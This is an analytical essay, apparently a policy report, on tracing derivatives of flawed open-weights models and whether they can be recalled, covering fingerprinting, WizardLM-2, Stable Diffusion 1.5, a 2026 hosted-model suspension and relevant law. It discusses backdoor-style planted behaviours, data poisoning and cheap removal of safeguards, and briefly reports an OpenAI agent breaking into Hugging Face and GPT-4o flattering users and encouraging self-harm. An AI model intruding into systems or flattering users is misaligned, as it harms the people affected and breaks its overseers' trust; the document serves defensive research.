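Similarity alone can't establish which of two models came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. A match between two derivatives therefore doesn't show which one could have passed a flaw to the other. MoTHer, an earlier method, infers which model came first from the distribution of the weights, but it needs the weight files.

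Ogawa and colleagues infer it from traces of the training data. Fine-tuning on a set of examples raises the probability that a model gives to the right answers in that set, and the model's own derivatives partly keep the increase. For each task, the researchers compare the average log-probability per token in two models. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the largest and second-largest changes from a candidate parent to a candidate child, and δ_min the lowest. The score for that pairing is

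s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|).

A true child should have improved on one task, the one its maker trained it on, and stayed about the same on the others.

Suppose somebody fine-tunes a base model on mathematics to make model A, raising the log-probability on mathematics by 0.5. They then fine-tune A on translation to make model B, raising the log-probability on translation by 0.6. From A to B, only translation changes, so the score is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. From the base to B, both tasks improve, so the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. From B to A, translation gets worse by 0.6, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The highest of these scores correctly identifies A as the parent of B. The method calculates a score for every ordered pair of models and selects the family tree with the highest total.

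The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models each from Llama and Qwen bases. When they had the fine-tuning examples, the method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of the models. With new examples of the same tasks, it was right for 56 per cent, against 51 per cent for a simpler method based on how often two models predict the same next token. Random guessing would be right for about 17 per cent in a seven-model tree. Accuracy varied between trees. With new examples, the method was right for only 23 per cent of the models descended from an eight-billion-parameter Llama, while assuming that every model came straight from the base would have been right for 33 per cent.

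Ogawa and colleagues regard the test with new examples as the realistic one for tracing inherited vulnerabilities, because investigators seldom have the training data for someone else's model. For comparison, they measured the distance between the models' full weights and identified every parent-child pair, though not which model was the parent, which suggests that access to weights helps a great deal.

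The method also assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows all the tasks anyone trained on. If A's maker had deleted A, the best remaining candidate for B's parent might be the base or some unrelated sibling. The method can't represent merged models correctly, because it allows each model only one parent. The main tests also specified which model was the base.

These limits matter less when the flaw was in the original base model, because the developer needs to know only that a model descends from that base. If the flaw first appeared in a later derivative, it becomes important to know which model in each linked pair was derived from the other.

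### Marks that developers plant

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before release to help identify its descendants later. One way is to train the model to give an arbitrary answer to a secret prompt, using the same technique as a backdoor. Anyone who knows the prompt can then test a suspect product through an ordinary chat window, which is useful when the weights are unavailable.

A positive result would be strong evidence of descent, because an unrelated model would almost never give the planted answer by chance. A negative result would be much weaker evidence against descent, because further fine-tuning might have erased the fingerprint. Cui and colleagues tested backdoors rather than fingerprints, but found that ordinary implants faded with further fine-tuning, while those designed to last usually survived.

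People can also remove a fingerprint or block it. Huang and colleagues erased most of the implanted fingerprints in their experiments without knowing the triggers, and the operator of a product could filter out strange prompts. If the developer publishes the secret prompt so that everyone can run the test, people can use it to train the response away. Developers also cannot add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

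An accidental flaw can sometimes serve the same purpose. Under-trained tokens survive most fine-tuning, so an investigator could ask a product to repeat the odd strings that a particular base model is known to fail on. If the product fails on the same strings, it probably has the same vocabulary and may well have the same base. Finke's experiment with GPT-5 needed only the ability to prompt the model in this way. An operator could defeat the test by repairing the tokens or rejecting the strings, but few would have thought to do so.

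### Who can find which derivatives

Anyone can list the correctly tagged public derivatives within minutes. Finding those with missing or incorrect tags takes more work, but an investigator can compare their weights with the flawed model's. The investigator could start with the most popular files, since a small fraction of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. Hugging Face is best placed to go further, because it holds every file and could calculate a fingerprint for each one as it arrives.

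Private derivatives are much harder for outsiders to find. The House committees learned about Airbnb's and DoorDash's models through document requests and briefings, which most researchers and developers can't demand. An operator can check its own models if it has kept records, but according to Cisco, organizations often fail to clearly record the changes they make to a downloaded model. For a product like Composer 2, an outsider has to infer the base model from the product's answers or from whatever details the service reveals.

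So premise 4 is true of a complete list. It is most serious for private systems, which can handle hundreds of thousands of cases a day without appearing in any repository. It is much weaker for public derivatives, because a well-equipped investigator could probably find most of them. Even then, a derivative's page shows which account uploaded it and how many times it has been downloaded, but not who is running it.

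## Whether a released model can be recalled

Even if the developer of a flawed base model finds most of its public derivatives, it can't recall them, because a recall depends on other people to stop using their copies.

Several measures resemble a recall but are weaker. A company that deprecates a model stops supporting or supplying it, usually because the model is old or few people use it, but copies elsewhere keep running. A patch is a repaired version that operators may or may not install. A ban forbids people to use or distribute a model, but enforcing it requires finding those who do.

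### Who could carry out each step

To fully recall an open-weights model, its developer needs help from hubs (sites such as Hugging Face that distribute model files), hosts (companies that run models for customers) and everyone with a private copy. The provider of a hosted model can recall it alone, because customers can reach it only on the provider's own machines.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weights model |
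|---|---|---|
| Identify copies and derivatives | The provider | Hubs for public files, each operator for private ones |
| Notify operators | The provider | Hubs and hosts for their own users, nobody for the rest |
| Stop distribution | The provider | Each hub separately |
| Disable or replace running copies | The provider | Each host for its customers, each operator for its own machines |
| Verify the result | The provider | Nobody for the complete set |

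Some developers collect a name and email address before each download, as Meta has done with Llama. That gives them a list of people to warn, but it leaves out anyone who got the file from someone else.

Announcing a removal in advance can also defeat it, by giving users time to copy the models elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, gave uploaders short notice that it would remove models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of users then gathered in a chat group to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, and that some shared a program that moved them in batches.

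### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers made the largest version of WizardLM-2, with 141 billion parameters, by fine-tuning a model from the French company Mistral, and published it in April 2024. Microsoft deleted it within hours. In a post that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised for accidentally skipping toxicity testing. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee whose account appears in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

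By then several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A hosting company, OctoAI, was already offering it to customers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says the company listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for "WizardLM" would not have found it.

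Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page still hosts one of the re-uploaded copies and shows 9,808 downloads in a single month. The page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute the files, so Microsoft would have had little legal basis for demanding their removal. Customers could still pay to use the model through OpenRouter 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it. No company has served it there since November 18, 2026, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page, which gives no reason.

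The Microsoft case is weak evidence of how people would respond to a dangerous flaw. Microsoft had announced that a test was missing, not that the model had done badly on one, so hosts had little reason to drop the model. But people copied it within hours, and a developer who discovers a flaw months after release would face far more copies.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a better test, because the complaint was serious and public. The company Runway created the model in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known child sexual abuse images and found many hundreds of matches. He recommended that models trained on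 the dataset "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

Eight months later, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes how its writers asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they still hosted it. The model disappeared from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, but Hugging Face denied having removed it. Runway had removed it, and told reporters that this was a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway did not publicly ask others to stop using the model.

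Civitai continued to offer Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. The site told IEEE Spectrum that it didn't know what data Runway had used, and that it would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse. A recall based on the training data would have to cover every derivative, however it behaves, because fine-tuning can't change what the base model was trained on, while a recall based on what models produce would require someone to test each derivative.

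New copies of the original also appeared on Hugging Face. The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of Runway's deleted page, and *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* points to a copy with the same hash as Runway's file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. A hub could therefore find and block exact copies automatically. But the archive also includes a version with the weights in 16-bit precision, and even that small change alters the hash. To catch converted files and derivatives, the hub would need the slower comparisons of weights that researchers use to establish descent.

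No developer or hub seems to have told the makers of derivatives what had happened to the base model. They could learn of it from messages such as one in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, where the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai wrote that the model was gone and advised people to use another, but didn't say why it was gone.

Hubs could have done more. When Runway first published the model, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. In the discussion preserved as *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face flagged the page and reserved the right to disable it while waiting for a formal legal request. Stability AI then withdrew the complaint, so we don't know whether Hugging Face would have complied, but it evidently believed it could remove the model.

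Hosts can go further by redirecting requests from one model to another. The company DeepInfra has replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a newer model because few customers used the older one. Its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page tells customers that their requests still work but now go to the replacement. The switch took effect in every customer's program without changes to their code, and it would work just as well in a recall.

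### Two hosted models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both for all customers. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time.

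Anthropic could also bring the models back selectively. Two weeks later the department allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to access Mythos 5, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported. The department then lifted its restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

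In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weights model, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

These cases strongly support the contrast behind premise 5, except that switching off a hosted model doesn't affect models that other developers have trained on its outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee write that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. If a hosted model passed a flaw to models trained this way, its provider would have no more control over them than Microsoft had over the copies of WizardLM-2.

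The June order also shows what can go wrong when one company can withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the model's safeguards. The company objected to "recalling" a product with hundreds of millions of users on that basis, and thought the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

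### Legal powers

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

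The Act defines "recall" for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models. Recalling a system means any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawing one means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under both definitions, a measure can count even if it fails. If the same reading applied to models, a developer might satisfy the Commission by deleting its own files, writing to the hubs and publishing a warning, while thousands of copies continued to run. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that.

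The request goes to the provider, and the maker of a derivative seldom counts as one. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed that someone who modifies a general-purpose model should become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the proposed threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

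Few derivatives come near that threshold. For a model of fixed size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to become a provider. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of that 5 trillion. The Commission would therefore normally have to address its request to the original developer, who has no control over the copies. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, so they could still act against a product built on a flawed derivative.

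California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, and stopping all copies of the model and its derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have had to shut down its own copies, but not those held by others.

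SB 1047 counted unmodified copies as derivatives, as well as copies fine-tuned using less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy using at least that many operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that the actions of derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, could be traced to those derivatives. Neither the European nor the Californian approach gives the original developer a practical way to disable a stranger's copy.

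The US government has relied on export controls. According to Lawfare, the June order was the first enforcement of those controls to restrict access to an AI model. An earlier rule had briefly put some model weights on the control list, but President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

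Any broader American law would face constitutional challenges. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings leaves the federal government little room to regulate open-weights models. Courts haven't settled whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. The administration's framework for advanced models was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models it covered.

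### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese open-weights models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove because a model, unlike a radio on a tower, can pass from one product to another under a new name.

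The chairmen are right about the search, but replacing a model is easier than their comparison implies. A carrier has to send people to each tower with new hardware, while a company that calls a model through a host may need only to change a setting and test the result. The chairmen estimate that replacing derivatives would take months, whereas the Huawei programme came years after the warning. A company that has fine-tuned a model on its own data must also repeat the fine-tuning on a new base.

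The committees' other example is the Chinese drone maker DJI. By December 2025, when Washington took steps to limit new drone models and parts from abroad, police forces, farmers and power companies already depended on DJI's products. Restricting new drone models doesn't remove the old ones, and a ban on new Chinese open-weights releases would likewise leave American companies with the Qwen files they had already downloaded.

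Restrictions would also affect a large part of the market. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weights models, according to a Mozilla report cited in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would hardly stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and he doubts that a few companies should control the most powerful systems. The committees reply that depending on Chinese models also carries risks. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

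### What a partial recall could achieve

Critics of open release point out that no amount of cooperation can guarantee a full recall. Casper and colleagues write that there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Defenders reply that a recall needn't reach every copy, since most use passes through a few hubs and hosts.

Both could be right, depending on who wants to keep the flawed model. If a model is dangerous because it can help criminals break into computers, those criminals will ignore a recall. The committees cite the Chinese company Zhipu, whose newest open-weights model can build complete cyberattacks on its own, and whose safeguards anyone can remove for a few thousand dollars. But an operator gains nothing by keeping a bias or a tokenizer fault, and a bank that learns its model misjudges applicants has good reasons to replace it. Most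 inherited flaws are like this, as is a planted behaviour that works against the operator.

For flaws of this kind, a simple calculation shows how far a partial recall might get. Suppose 1,000 systems run a flawed model, 700 of them through hosts and 300 on the operators' own machines. All the hosts switch to a repaired version. Half of the other operators hear about the flaw, and four-fifths of those act on it. The number of flawed systems still running is

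300 − (300 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 180,

so the recall has reached 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real proportion of hosted systems varies by model and is largely unknown. The developer would also have no means of confirming the result, because the 180 systems include 150 whose operators never heard of the problem and so never reported anything.

The evidence that a model can be recalled is stronger for hosts than for hubs. DeepInfra could redirect all its customers at once, but when a hub has deleted a file, people have repeatedly uploaded it to another page or site. An attacker who planted a behaviour in a model could also use it before a recall began, and 180 systems might be enough for serious harm.

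Not every operator needs to replace a flawed model at once. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environments in which it runs. An operator who learns of a planted command, for instance, can stop the agent from installing programs while waiting for a repair. To do this, the operator must have heard of the flaw and know that the product's model descends from the flawed one.

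### Independence from the vendor

Defenders of open weights also have an argument that doesn't depend on recall. Anyone who holds the file can keep using it, whatever its developer or a government decides. When Anthropic withdrew its models, allied governments that were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the French politician Bruno Retailleau, who warned that a country dependent on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

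A US presidential memorandum from the week before the order had already told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable or substantially change an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Open weights are attractive for that purpose because the developer can't switch off a customer's copy, but this also makes them hard to recall.

Many users of open models don't have this independence, because a hosting company runs the model for them. On May 8, 2026, the internet company Cloudflare gave its customers 22 days' notice that it would retire more than a dozen open models. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations* (2026) adds that requests for one of them, Kimi K2.5, would automatically go to a newer and more expensive version. These customers had no more control over the change than users of a closed model, but they could have downloaded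 the weights and run the model elsewhere, which Anthropic's customers could not.

Open weights also let outsiders examine and repair a model. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier, and Perplexity's R1 1776 shows that another company can retrain a released model to remove an unwanted disposition. Hall reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weights model. However, open weights also let people remove safeguards, and a repaired version helps only those who install it.

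### How quickly old models disappear

Hosts retire models slowly. If operators replaced their models every few months, most flaws would soon go out of use without a recall. Cloudflare's retirement list for May 2026 included versions of Llama 2 from July 2023 and Mistral 7B from September 2023, both more than two and a half years old. It also included Hermes 2 Pro and SQLCoder, which other developers had fine-tuned from earlier models. In August DigitalOcean (2026) retired Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's distilled Llama model and two Qwen3 models. The first two had been public for about 20 months.

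A host may keep offering a model long after most customers have stopped using it, so these dates are closer to an upper limit on heavy use than to an average. In the OpenRouter data described earlier, Llama's share of tokens had already fallen to zero in August 2025. Private copies can last much longer because no host can retire them. The small search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, from 2021, was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2026.

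To compare waiting with a recall, suppose that 5 per cent of a flawed model's remaining users move to something else each month. After a year 54 per cent are left, and the share falls to 18 per cent only after about 33 months, since

0.95³³ ≈ 0.18.

The imperfect recall in the earlier example would reach that point almost immediately. The 5 per cent rate is a guess, but a recall that misses nearly a fifth of users can still prevent years of harm unless replacement is very fast.

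Replacing a model may not fix its flaws, either. DigitalOcean advised users of Qwen3-32B to move to Qwen3.5, and users of DeepSeek's distilled model to move to DeepSeek V4. In Frank's tests, the Qwen3.5 models refused less often than Qwen3-8B but gave more slanted answers, so a customer who followed such advice to avoid political censorship might get a more biased model.

### Whether derivatives adopt a corrected base

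When a developer publishes a corrected base model, existing derivatives don't change, because each contains its own copy of the old weights. Suppose the correction changes the base from θ₀ to θ₀ + F, and a derivative has weights θ₀ + Δ. Its maker can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, or try adding the correction directly:

(θ₀ + Δ) + F.

Adding the base model's correction, F, to the fine-tuning change, Δ, takes almost no compute and is most likely to work if both are small and affect different behaviour. If the fine-tuning is stored as an adapter, the operator can simply load it on top of the corrected base. But Δ was fitted to the old weights, so the combined model may behave differently from both the corrected base and the original derivative. F may also fail to remove the flaw if fine-tuning has changed how it works inside the model, so somebody has to test each combination.

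Nobody appears to have measured how many makers of derivatives switch to a safer version of their base model when one is released, but the example of Stable Diffusion is discouraging. Stability AI says that it filtered the training data for later versions and added stronger safeguards. Those versions were available in August 2024, yet version 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face. People may have stayed with it for the hundreds of derivatives built on it, or because they disliked the newer versions or their filters.

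Software developers have faced a similar problem with old code libraries, and tools now warn them when a program contains a component with a known fault. A tool like this for models would need an inventory such as the bill of materials that Cisco recommends.

### Preventing flaws before release

A recall will always be incomplete, so a developer gains much more by finding flaws before publishing the weights. The simplest mistake is to miss a test, as Microsoft did with its toxicity test. But an ordinary test covers only the model as released, and some flaws, such as the planted behaviours that Gloaguen and colleagues studied, appear only after fine-tuning. A developer should therefore also fine-tune the model in several likely ways and test the results. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weights model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests after deliberately harmful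 fine-tuning.

Developers can also train safeguards to resist removal, though with limited success so far. The creators of such methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

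A staged release postpones the point at which recall becomes impossible. The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, lets customers fine-tune it there, and monitors how they use it. If a flaw appears, the developer can still withdraw every copy. This approach would probably reveal common flaws more reliably than it would reveal a planted behaviour whose trigger no customer types. It also works only if the developer is willing to wait while competitors release their models.

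Casper and colleagues discuss ways to publish only part of a model during this period. In split deployment, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's, so the developer can stop the model by switching off its part. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another option is to compute on encrypted inputs and weights, but this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than modern language models.

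Filtering the pretraining data is the most promising way for a developer to benefit from inheritance. If a model never learns how to make a biological weapon, its derivatives start out without that knowledge too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, and that the resulting ignorance withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. Several people, including O'Brien, worked on both papers, so this summary isn't an independent assessment.

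The filter also removed many harmless documents. A model that lacks the filtered knowledge can still answer dangerous questions if a user gives it a relevant textbook or scientific paper, so the protection weakens when an agent can search the web. Filtering can fail even without such help. In a separate test, OpenAI researchers found that one version of filtering had little effect on gpt-oss.

The kind of trait matters more for inherited flaws than these limitations do. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering lasts best when it removes whole areas of science or engineering. It doesn't durably prevent simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, perhaps because a little fine-tuning can teach them again. Tice and colleagues had more success with a disposition, but mainly by adding stories of well-behaved AI systems, whose effect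 largely survived post-training. They didn't test whether it would survive the many kinds of fine-tuning that a popular release goes through.

A filter can remove only what its designers thought to look for. A filter for dangerous biology, for example, isn't designed to catch the poisoned text that Zhang and colleagues used to plant lasting behaviours. The developer may also discover mistakes in the filter only at the end of a long training run, and then has to choose between paying for another run and releasing the model as it is.
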